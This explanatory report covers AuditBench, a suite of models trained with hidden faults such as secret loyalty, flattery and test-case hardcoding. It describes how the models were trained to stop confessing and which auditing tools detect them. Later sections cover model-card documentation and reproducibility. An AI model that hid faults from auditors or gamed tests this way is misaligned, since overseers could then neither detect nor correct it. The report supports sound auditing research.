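In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", each with one of 14 faults. Some faults, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents references when a user asks for sources on AI safety, and a third gives Anthropic researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally.

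AuditBench has four models for each fault, one for each combination of two ways of training the fault in and two ways of hiding it. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the fault, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 showed the fault.

After this training the models often described their faults when questioned, which the researchers call confessing. In their release post of 10 March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confessions on about 9% of test prompts for models trained on transcripts and 51% for those trained on documents. To hide the faults, they had another language model rewrite confessions to remove the revealing parts. They then trained half of the models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used only good answers, including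 the rewritten ones. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. KTO cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%, and SFT reduced them less.

The release includes the models, their training data, the code that produced them, and the program that audits them. Users also need the system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues always used one saying that the model was PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, and they report that training on documents produces the fault when the model is prompted to act as PRISM-4. Without that prompt, users may see the fault less often or not at all.

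### Which auditing tools helped

The auditor in these tests was a program built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with an AuditBench model, set the system prompt and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses at the fault, and a language model judged whether any was right. The researchers tested 13 set-ups, each 16 times on every model, or about 11,600 investigations in total.

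Three of the tools change how the auditor gets text out of the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the answer. User sampling asks the model for the user's next message. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a plain text. The scaffolded versions add another language model, which writes a varied batch of inputs and returns all the results to the auditor. These are the success rates over all the models, from the copy of the paper of 1 October 2026:

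| Tool, in addition to chat | Fault among the ten guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, a program that runs prepared test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering for honesty, which alters the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

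The auditor used the plain tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the auditor never tried it. It could also lose time on a misleading tool. For example, models steered for honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed up those admissions.

The auditor's success rate differed greatly between training methods. Across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with their faults hidden using SFT, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained on transcripts with their faults hidden using KTO. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. On the transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and no tool beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

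The success of tools that read or alter a model's internal activity also depended on how the model was trained. Five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with SFT, but lowered it by three to four points on the KTO models. Another result came from the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It helped the auditor identify a model hostile to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 using chat alone, but that model was also document-trained with SFT.

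The researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the models, covering six faults, and the published results by fault include those six, which may favour the tools. All 12 models had SFT, so the tools may also suit that kind of model best. The figures have changed over time. In the March release post, the success rate with chat alone was about 37%, and for the regulation model it was 0%. A writer who quotes an AuditBench score therefore needs to say which text it came from.

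### What Hugging Face users find

The models are on Hugging Face under an account called auditing-agents. On 22 June 2026 its page listed 154 models and 53 datasets, with no description and no index of which repositories make up the 56. Some of the extra repositories are probably models from before the hiding stage. *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, an outside project that uses the models, lists three hiding settings, one of them no hiding, which makes 84 Llama models. Other repositories are copies built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Others are for research sandbagging, a behaviour that isn't among the 14 faults in the paper.

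Users have to decode repository names such as `qwen_32b_synth_docs_only_then_redteam_low_hardcode_test_cases`. Someone who knows the paper can work out the base model, the training on synthetic documents and the fault, which is writing code that only passes the visible tests. `redteam_low` presumably refers to the training to hide the fault, but the name doesn't show whether that training used SFT or KTO. This part of the name most needs explaining because the KTO models are much harder to audit.

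The model cards are very probably the blank template that Hugging Face's software generates, and they do not link to the paper:

- On 9 June 2026, Hugging Face's page for *AuditBench* showed no models citing the paper and one dataset. At that date, then, none of the models' cards can have had an arXiv link.
- In the copy of 29 September 2025, the card in auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep* had arrived in a commit labelled "Upload model". It was 5.17 kB, about the size of the unfilled template, and nobody had changed it since.
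- The 26 May 2026 copy of auditing-agents' *qwen_14b_transcripts_only_defend_objects* had only the site's automatic loading instructions, which don't include the PRISM-4 system prompt.

In the September copy, the card was about a month old, but someone had uploaded the adapter's weights, settings and tokenizer again four days earlier. Only the commit history recorded the replacement, so anyone relying on the card would have missed it.

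Blank cards also affect people who have never heard of AuditBench. Another Hugging Face account, introspection-auditing, published a model whose name contains "prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty". It is probably an AuditBench model or closely related to one, since secret loyalty is the paper's name for the pro-Russian fault. Featherless, a company that hosts models for paying users, offered it for chat. On 24 April 2026, Featherless' *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty* described it as intended for "general language generation tasks" and noted that the card gave no details of its training. Another Featherless summary reports that several fields of the card read "More Information Needed". A one-sentence warning on the card would have let the company know that the model was unsuitable for ordinary use.

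### Two sizes of Qwen

Sheshadri and colleagues name Qwen3-32B as the second base model in the release post, but Qwen 3 14B in the October copy of the paper. Hugging Face has repositories for both sizes, so "the Qwen version of AuditBench" could mean either. The researchers may have trained both and reported only one in the paper, but no card explains this.

Outsiders have mainly tested the 14B Qwen copies, and the results suggest that these are less reliable than the Llama originals. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 of them, all trained on transcripts and hidden with KTO, for models that clearly had their documented fault. To pass, a model had to show the fault in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and its rate had to exceed ordinary Qwen's by at least 20 percentage points even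 at the low end of the statistical uncertainty. Seven passed. The failures included the models meant to show flattery, deference to users and secret loyalty.

This is a strict test that uses the outsiders' own prompts and judge, and some of the faults are meant to be subtle. Still, an auditor who finds nothing in the Qwen secret-loyalty model can't tell whether the method failed or the fault was too weak to find. The card should give the fault's measured rate, the prompts used to measure it, and the base model's rate on the same prompts.

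### How the training method changes the result

The AuditBench results could mean that documents leave traces that are easier to find than those left by transcripts. But the researchers didn't match how strongly the models showed their faults, so some models may have been harder to audit because their faults were weaker. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They trained 61 small models, with about a billion weights each, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

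AuditBench used seven training recipes. Six came from three methods (transcripts, synthetic documents and DPO), each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh rewrote or extended the data of the base model's own DPO stage, so that the quirk entered during ordinary training. Adjusting the amount of data and the learning rate made models with the same quirk show it about equally often, nearly all within six percentage points of one reference model.

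Large differences remained, but no recipe was consistently the easiest to audit. The order changed with the quirk, the auditing tool and the base model. The models with the quirk built into the ordinary DPO stage were usually among the hardest. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier researchers had found to hide a quirk, made activation oracles less accurate in two of eight comparisons and more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four. When the researchers retrained the cake models on the same data in a different order, the scores hardly changed, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences. They didn't repeat this check for the other two quirks.

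They also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the outputs of either the first set or models that only had the quirk described in their prompt. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, 16.3% in students of those models, and 5.6% in students of DPO-trained models. An auditing tool could therefore look useful or nearly useless depending on which of these models its developers tested it on, although users would see the quirk about as often in each.

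A card should give the source of the training data as well as the name of the recipe. When Szablewski and colleagues replaced the data for the submarine quirk with synthetic examples and kept the recipe and strength the same, the quirk became harder to find. The card should also give the base model and its commit, because the best results came from tools that compared a model's internal activity with that of its base model. These experiments used very small models and harmless quirks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a 70-billion-weight model with a concealed fault. But they support AuditBench's finding that a tool's score on models trained in one way is weak evidence about models trained in another.

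Training a hidden fault into a model can also damage it in unrelated ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models from the Pando suite, trained to give yes-or-no answers by a hidden rule. These models scored 85.7% as high as their base model on a test of general chat, and 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the base model's. Retraining with DPO repaired much of the damage. The models that recovered the most general ability were also those in which the logit lens, an auditing tool that turns internal activity into words, improved the most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can fail because the model is damaged.

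Wang and colleagues also checked what the developers of 11 earlier sets had reported. All 11 reported how often the fault appeared, but none gave a full measure of general chat ability. Wang and colleagues credit AuditBench only with reporting how often the fault appeared, although the October copy of the AuditBench paper refers to an appendix on unintended behaviours and how well the models follow instructions.

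The recommended repair is to average the faulty model with its base model, which for an adapter amounts to changing one scaling number in its settings file. Two repositories could then hold identical weights but show the fault at different rates. Documenting the commit hash would distinguish them, since a hash of the weights file alone would be the same for both.

### Are the models "fried"?

In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argued that many public model organisms, including AuditBench's, are too damaged to stand in for real systems. Most did almost as well as their base models on a test of general knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably and had less consistent preferences. The AuditBench model that defers to users, built on Qwen 14B, used the format for written reasoning correctly 56% of the time, compared with 100% for its base model.

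The document-trained Qwen 14B models also repeated their training material. The team collected 18,584 outputs without the PRISM-4 system prompt, and 15.2% of them mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. Of 300 sampled from these, 41% had no connection to the user's prompt, and about half of that group described the hidden fault as if it were established fact. The flattery model, when asked what inspired an unnamed book's author, answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

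One of AuditBench's authors, apparently Sheshadri, replied in the comments that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new chat template with no place for it, and that this probably explained the broken format. The reply added that the core results all came from the Llama models. This seems a good answer to the criticism about reasoning, but the information isn't on any model card that outsiders could have been expected to read, and the people who ran the tests learned it only after publishing them.

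Another commenter thought "fried" was the wrong word, because models trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow some instructions less well, and the small drop in general knowledge was not worrying. This commenter thought the real defect was that the faults are too obvious for a hard auditing test, and the leaked text supports that. In the same thread, a group of independent researchers wrote that a tool for finding such leaks had identified 73% of the AuditBench faults on average, more than any tool in the original paper, though they had not yet published the result. They warned that a future model that deceives people would not leak its training data in this way, so success on AuditBench could make a tool look better than it is.

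Both sides support adding the same information for users to the card: the chat template, whether the model can reason in writing, and any known leaks. The leaks matter especially to someone planning a blind test.

### Warning users without giving away the answer

An investigator who downloads a repository ending in `secret_loyalty` learns the model's hidden fault from the name. This doesn't affect AuditBench's own experiments, because they identify the model to the auditing program only as PRISM-4, but it does spoil tests with human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such a test can't be repeated with people who already know the fault.

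Coded names, such as `auditbench-017`, would do little to protect the test, because the paper lists all 14 faults and the auditor is allowed ten guesses. Someone who knew the list could submit any ten faults for a randomly chosen model and be right 71% of the time without looking at the model, compared with 58.0% for the best tool. A language model trained on text from after the release might also know the list. The training datasets have revealing names too, such as `transcripts_for_defend_objects`, and the document-trained models leak their source material. Coded names work only if the developers also withhold the list of faults, the training data and the paper's examples until the test is over. On a site where model cards are blank, coded names would also remove the only warning that users now get.

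A separate key is a file that matches each repository to its fault, and investigators agree not to open it. It takes developers almost no effort to make, and researchers can look up a fault when they need it to interpret a result. But it depends on investigators' honesty, and an automated investigator with internet access might open it without anyone noticing. Developers could put the key behind an access form like WildGuard's, but somebody would then have to answer requests for years, and people with a good reason to know the fault would have to wait.

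The third option is to put a general warning on the card and leave the details in the paper. The card would say, "This model has a deliberately trained hidden fault. Use it only for auditing research." A company like Featherless doesn't need to know which fault a model has to decide against offering it for chat, so this warning is enough for the people at most risk of misusing it. It does less to keep the faults secret, because the card should link to the paper, which lists them.

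Even the training method on a model card gives auditors a hint. An auditor who knows the AuditBench results and reads "synthetic documents" on the card will try text completion first. Leaving the method out would be worse, because nobody could then interpret a tool's score on that model.

Model cards should disclose hidden faults by default, mainly because testers can remove the disclosure for a blind test, but someone who finds the model on a hosting site can't supply a warning that the developers left out. The organiser of a blind test can download a repository, rename the folder, delete the card and hand over the rest, as long as the investigators have not studied the paper and cannot look the model up. For AuditBench, a general warning on every card and one public key would serve both testers and users. The key would have to list all 154 repositories, with the base model, training method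 and hiding method of each, and mark the 56 that belong to the benchmark.

To test investigators who have read the paper, organisers still need faults that aren't on the published list. AuditBench's developers released the code for making the models, so an organiser could train a model with a new fault, keep its description private until the investigators have submitted their guesses, and then publish the weights with a complete card.

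## NeurIPS and ICML, and what conferences ask and check

Hugging Face hosts models with blank cards, such as those in AuditBench's repositories. Conferences can demand more because researchers want their papers accepted. NeurIPS asks authors about reproducibility, licences and documentation, but mostly doesn't check their answers. Outsiders do more of the checking, usually after acceptance. In the summer of 2026, volunteers used AI agents to test claims from about a third of the papers at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning.

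### Five questions for people who release a model

In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist and attach it to the end of the paper, where it doesn't count towards the limit of nine pages. NeurIPS has warned that it rejects papers without the checklist before review. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, a study of tests for AI agents, print all 16 questions with their own answers. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" (not applicable) and give a short reason. Five of the questions matter most for released models:

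| Subject | What authors should provide | When "N/A" is allowed | Consequence of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility of results | All the information needed to reproduce the main results, even if they release no code | The paper has no experiments | NeurIPS warns that reviewers will take it badly |
| Access to data and code | Open access, with the exact command and software environment | The paper has no experiments that need code | Acceptable, unless code is central to the contribution, as in a new benchmark |
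| Safeguards | Protection against misuse if they release a high-risk model or dataset | The paper poses no such risk | None stated |
| Existing assets (other people's models, data and code) | Credit to the creators, the name of the licence, the version used and, if possible, a web address | The paper uses no existing assets | None stated |
| New assets | Documentation of training, licence and limitations, supplied with the asset | The paper releases no new assets | None stated |

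Developers of a new model can meet the first requirement by letting others use the model or explaining how to rebuild it. NeurIPS accepts restricted access, for example for registered users only, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results. Public weights qualify, but the requirement covers the whole experiment. Authors who score answers with a safeguard model and leave out its prompt template should arguably answer "no".

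A "yes" on reproducibility can come with conditions. Yang and colleagues answered "yes" and explained that they had queried commercial models without a fixed random seed. They kept the models' answers, but nobody can generate exactly the same ones. Anyone who tallied only the one-word answers across many papers would miss this.

The safeguards question gives authors the most discretion, because they decide whether their own release is risky. Developers of a harm classifier can usually justify answering "N/A". The answer is less obvious for a model with a hidden fault, or for the unfiltered baseline in a study of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that their Deep Ignorance models are weaker than other open models, which would be a reasonable argument for "N/A". For risky releases, NeurIPS suggests access conditions or safety filters. Ai2's access form for WildGuard is an example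 of an access condition.

For existing assets, NeurIPS asks authors to state the version but doesn't ask for a commit hash, which would be the most exact way to give it. Authors could satisfy the wording with "Llama Guard 3", a name that covers several models. NeurIPS also asks authors to cite the original paper behind the datasets and code they use. Authors who apply that advice to models will find no paper to cite for Llama Guard 4.

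The question on new assets comes closest to requiring a model card. NeurIPS wants authors to use a structured template, and its handbook lists Mitchell and colleagues' model card paper as suggested reading. But NeurIPS does not require a card on the site where people download the model. Yang and colleagues, who released data but no model, answered "yes" because they had described the data in the paper and in a README in their supplementary files.

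Anonymous review also limits what reviewers can check. Authors must anonymise all documentation at submission, including any linked model page, so the card reviewers read can't include the developers' names or a citation record. NeurIPS expects authors to supply links to the real repositories after acceptance, when the reviewers have already finished.

### Who checks the answers

Reviewers may use the checklist as an aid, but NeurIPS tells them that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. This leniency is meant to encourage authors to be open about limitations, which NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, where authors usually put their code.

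Ethical concerns are handled separately. A reviewer can flag a submission, and a committee then comments on it. The committee can't reject the paper, although the programme chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS can also investigate breaches of its Code of Ethics after publication and revoke a paper's published status. The code only recommends that researchers consider documentation and licences for released models, so a blank model card alone seems unlikely to lead to rejection or revocation.

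Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, write that checklist answers are rarely tested against the code because reading an unfamiliar codebase takes volunteers too long. They built AuditOwl, a program that uses a language model to compare a paper's claims with its code, and ran it on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from the main track of NeurIPS 2025.

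AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most involved missing code or code that differed from the method in the paper. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged two to be wrong and ten to be trivial. AuditOwl found the code behind every traced result in only 8% of the papers.

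The human check makes the discrepancies fairly believable. It offers less support for the 8% figure, because it covered reported discrepancies and the figure also depends on how well the program finds code. Even so, a "yes" on the checklist is weak evidence that an outsider could rerun the whole paper.

### New rules for datasets, but not for models

The Evaluations and Datasets track, apparently the successor to the track in which WildGuard appeared, has a stricter rule. Every dataset submitted to it must include "Responsible AI" metadata in its Croissant file, a standard machine-readable description of the dataset (NeurIPS, May 2026 newsletter). The rule is meant to make datasets more transparent and encourage responsible use.

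In its main track handbook, NeurIPS also encourages authors who release new datasets to choose a repository that will preserve the data for the long term, obtain a persistent identifier such as a DOI, and follow a metadata standard. It asks authors who can't do this to explain why. The handbook's advice on submitting code and data has no equivalent list for model weights.

A safeguard model's developers would therefore have to describe their test set in a fixed format if they submitted it to the Evaluations and Datasets track, but they could describe the classifier itself in free text. This is odd for safety work, because a classifier's scores also depend on its prompt template and category list.

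### A track for people who check published results

In 2018 Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which invited researchers to choose a published paper, try to reproduce it and report the results. Lecturers at the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. According to *MLRC 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026), the challenge is now an official NeurIPS track, after eight years of separate events, journal publications and poster sessions.

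NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) invites reproductions, replications, tests of whether a result holds in new settings, and tools for this kind of work. The results being checked must come from papers published since 2025 in leading machine-learning conferences or journals. The ICLR 2026 version of *Deep Ignorance* and the safeguard paper *PolyGuard* should qualify. *WildGuard*, from 2024, seems too old. Llama Guard 4 has a model card but no paper, so even a useful study of its reported error rates seems to fall outside the scope.

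Before NeurIPS considers a study for the track, the study must pass peer review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open reviews and no fixed submission dates. For 2026, TMLR had to accept the study, as it stood or with minor revisions, by 30 September. The authors or a TMLR editor can then propose it for the track, whose committee mainly checks that it fits the scope. NeurIPS scheduled the announcement of accepted papers for 7 October and the presentations for December in Sydney.

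The main change is that people can now get a journal paper and a place at NeurIPS, the field's best-known conference, for checking someone else's work, such as by finding that a classifier's accuracy depends on an undocumented threshold. The organisers acknowledge that the field rewards novelty, which a reproduction lacks by design. NeurIPS values a careful reproduction that fails as much as one that succeeds, because a track that favoured confirmations would give a misleading picture of the literature.

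The track doesn't require NeurIPS to check the papers it accepts. Volunteers choose which papers to check, and they can ignore one that is inconvenient or expensive to check for years. The call strongly recommends that authors share their code and archive it with Software Heritage, which gives source code a permanent identifier, but it makes no similar recommendation for weights.

These papers are presented at NeurIPS but published in TMLR, so their BibTeX entries should use `@article` and name TMLR as the journal. The NeurIPS proceedings don't include them, though it is easy to cite them that way by mistake.

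### Agents test claims from 2,226 ICML papers

Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing preprints, took a much faster approach. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, they invited people to reproduce ICML 2026 papers using coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The logbooks cover about a third of the 6,552 papers ICML accepted, a total given in Kommersant's *Рекорды, робототехника и эффективность* (2026).

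The agents received their instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), a guide written for them:

1. Read the paper and any public code, and give each main claim its own page in the logbook.
2. Try the code in a small local run. Then, wherever feasible, run at least one larger experiment on Hugging Face's hardware. If the authors released nothing, attempt an independent version.
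3. Record the command, the hardware, the result and the scale of the experiment compared with the paper's.
4. Label a reduced experiment "toy" and state what prevented a full one.
5. Publish the scripts, logs, data and checkpoints.

A language model acting as judge then read each logbook and labeled each claim verified, falsified, toy or inconclusive.

The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It treated 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. These groups overlap, since one paper can have both a verified claim and a falsified one.

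None of these percentages is a reproducibility rate for ICML, because participants picked the papers and the 51% includes papers with one verified claim and several untested ones. In many of the inconclusive cases, the authors hadn't released the files the agents needed, or the agents had run only a small test. Developers of a safety model can prevent the first problem by publishing the weights, test prompts and scoring code.

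Abid reports some valuable findings, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long. In other cases, the experiments were too short to reveal a counterexample that appeared later. Authors contacted by the organisers confirmed several problems and began correcting them. But reviewers also disproved some of the falsifications the agents claimed, and Abid concludes that people still have to supervise this kind of work.

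### Why two agents can disagree about one claim

The best account of the conflicts comes from a commenter in a Hugging Face thread started by ProCreations, a participant provisionally in second place. The commenter rebuilt the ranking from the public files and found 405 cases, in 240 papers, where the judge had marked the same claim "verified" in one logbook and "falsified" in another. This is one person's count, but the number of papers nearly matches Abid's 242.

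One of these cases concerned a mathematical claim about a range of values that included its end point, 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested that end point at 60 widths and found that the claim failed there. Another participant's agent tested four values well inside the range at three widths. It also saw a failure at 0.66, close to the end point, but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its conclusion. A verdict therefore describes the logbook more than the paper, as the commenter put it. ProCreations' experiment was clearly better, but a reader has to open the logbooks to see that.

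Other features of the event matter for anyone tempted to quote a verdict:

- **Speed.** ProCreations produced 352 judged logbooks in 19 days, or more than 18 a day, so the participant can't have examined each one closely. The scoring rewarded quantity, although it gave falsified claims the same two points as verified ones and so didn't push people towards confirming papers.
- **Money.** In its announcement, Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, and Hugging Face (2026) had allocated all of it by 17 July. At $2.50 an hour, $20 pays for eight hours on one graphics processor. A single fine-tuning attack on a Deep Ignorance model takes about 34.
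- **Substitutions.** If an experiment's underlying model isn't the paper's own contribution, agents could replace it with a similar open model, and a documented replacement didn't count as "toy".
- **Missing records.** Hugging Face (2026) didn't require participants to publish their agents' full sessions to receive a verdict. The logbook shows the commands and results, but a reader may not see which attempts the agent abandoned.

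The rule on substitutions is the most serious problem for safety papers. Suppose a paper reports that a safeguard model judged 20% of a chatbot's answers harmful. An agent that scores the answers with a different classifier and also gets 20% has shown something useful about the finding, but it hasn't reproduced the published score. If the agent gets a different number, nobody can tell whether the paper or the new classifier is the cause.

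Better workflows may reduce some of these problems. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports that prompting an agent to replicate a paper doesn't reliably make it check whether its evidence supports the claims. The paper proposes a procedure in which the agent turns each chosen claim into a target with recorded evidence. This would help with careless logbooks, but not with unpublished weights.

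### Invented references

Agents can also damage the literature that people use agents to check. A chatbot asked for sources may cite a paper that doesn't exist, giving it a plausible title and authors and a real conference. It may also combine details from several real papers into one reference.

GPTZero, a company that sells a checking tool, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 of them, or about 1% of the papers. GPTZero profits from concern about such errors, so its examples are worth checking independently, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. An invented reference means that the authors cited something they had never read, so a reader may reasonably wonder what else they left unchecked, even though it doesn't show that the paper's experiments are wrong.

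NeurIPS states in its 2026 handbook that invented citations violate its Code of Conduct. Authors may use any writing tool but are responsible for everything in the paper, including the references. An AI system can't be an author. NeurIPS (2026) repeats in its reviewing guidance that authors must avoid invented citations and results.

The checklist does little to enforce this. None of its 16 questions is about whether the references exist. The last one is about language models, but authors need to declare their use only if it is an important or unusual part of the research method. A researcher who had a chatbot compile the reference list could truthfully answer "N/A" and still break the conference's rules.

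A model card's citation record gets even less scrutiny, since conference reviewers don't approve public cards. But a writer can catch most errors in it in a few minutes.

### How to check a citation record copied from a card

1. **Open the identifier.** Follow the DOI or look up the arXiv number, and compare the title and authors with the record. A working link isn't enough, because an invented reference can carry the number of an unrelated paper.
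2. **Search for the exact title** if the record has no identifier or the link fails. Try arXiv, OpenReview and the proceedings of the conference named in the record. If the paper doesn't turn up, ask the model's developers for the correct reference, and leave the record out until they answer.
3. **Copy the authors from the paper itself.** Check the spelling and order on the first page of the version being cited. Two versions can differ, as the order of WildGuard's first two authors does.
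4. **Look for a later publication**, since the card may still cite only the preprint, as WildGuard's does. For ICML 2026, PMLR's *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the authors and page numbers and offers a citation to download. PMLR published that volume on 29 September, 11 weeks after the conference ended, so someone who looked in August would have had to look again.
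5. **Confirm the kind of acceptance.** A listing on a conference website may be for a workshop paper, as with *Deep Ignorance* at NeurIPS 2025. The proceedings or the paper's first page are better evidence.
6. **Check that the paper describes this model.** Search the text for the model's name and version. The paper listed on the Llama Guard 4 card would fail this test.
7. **Add what the record lacks.** Give the preprint version if the numbers come from a preprint, and cite the model's repository separately with its full commit hash.

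A completely invented citation record would normally fail the first or second step. An outdated record, like the one on the Deep Ignorance model card, passes both, so writers who check only that the paper exists will keep copying it.

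## What surveys of model cards find missing

WildGuard, Llama Guard and the other releases described so far are single cases. Surveys of thousands of Hugging Face model cards can show how common their gaps are. In these surveys, most developers write something about training, but far fewer report limitations, test results or a citation. The surveys cover models of every kind, from image generators to hobbyists' fine-tunes. A search of arXiv for papers from 2025 onward found no survey of safety models specifically, though one may exist, so conclusions about safety models have to be inferred from these general samples.

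### The baseline from 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, listed all 74,970 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers removed tables, code, links and images from the cards, then used keywords in the headings and text to sort the sections into types such as training, evaluation and citation.

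Training was the most common section, at 74.3% of cards, and environmental impact was the least common, at 2.0%. Citation sections (14.4%) were rarer than evaluation (15.4%) or limitations (17.4%), although the abstract names those two, along with environmental impact, as the sections that developers filled in least. The share of cards with a citation section was also falling by about 0.17 percentage points a week, after adjustment for the type of model.

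Filled-in sections often lacked basic details. Liang and colleagues used software to group sentences by theme, and found results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections and a description of the test data in 37.8%. The true shares are probably higher, because many developers put their scores in tables, which the researchers had removed. Among training sections, 39.5% gave settings such as the number of passes over the data. That is about 29% of all cards, so most people who wanted to repeat the training would have had to look elsewhere.

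### Do better cards bring more downloads?

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. They picked 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded and had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

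In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday.

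At most, the experiment shows that a detailed card sometimes increases downloads of a model that is already popular and has almost no documentation. It doesn't show which part of the card attracted users. Download counts also can't show whether users ran the model correctly or cited the right paper.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same association in a much larger observational study, *Learning From the Best*. They collected data on 2.67 million repositories on 28 February 2026 and kept 66,909 models. They compared the top 10% of models by downloads in the past month with the bottom 80%, then repeated the comparison for likes. The median card had 451 words in the top group by downloads and 234 in the bottom group. Popular models also linked to more arXiv papers, and their cards more often contained a BibTeX entry. The differences were small. For BibTeX, the strength of the association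 was 0.18 by downloads and 0.15 by likes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues state that these results aren't causal. Well-known laboratories may both write longer cards and attract more users, and the study doesn't control for a developer's reputation. Popularity may also lead to better cards, because models with many users get more questions and more attention from Hugging Face's staff. A developer who wants downloads has some reason to write a proper card, but no reliable estimate of how many downloads it would add.

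### Newer counts

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined Hugging Face as of 15 June 2024. They filtered 700,072 repositories down to 456,545 ready-to-use models and searched their cards for evaluation results, risks and limitations, and carbon emissions. Unlike Liang and colleagues, they discarded placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software adds to new cards automatically.

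They then studied 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. (The abstract gives the number as 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped.) The odds that a card documented risks were about 2.5 times as high if it also reported an evaluation. But among 789 of these models that had competed on a public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to document risks. Only about 69 of the 789 documented any risks, so this second result is based on few cards.

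Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, studied only 100 cards but graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered evaluation metrics, and about 65% covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. The 11 topics did not include citation. The table gives the share of cards or models that covered each subject.

| Sample | Evaluation | Limitations or risks | Environmental impact | Citation section |
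|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues: 32,111 cards, 2022 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 2.0% | 14.4% |
| Liang and colleagues: the 100 most downloaded models | 47.0% | 39.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues: 456,545 usable models, 2024 | 15.9% | 2.2% | 0.7% | Not counted |
| Chakraborti and colleagues: 7,092 models with public training data, 2024 | 23.2% | 7.9% | 2.0% | Not counted |
| Mamirov and colleagues: 100 cards, 2025 | Over 90% | No figure in the text | Not counted | Not counted |

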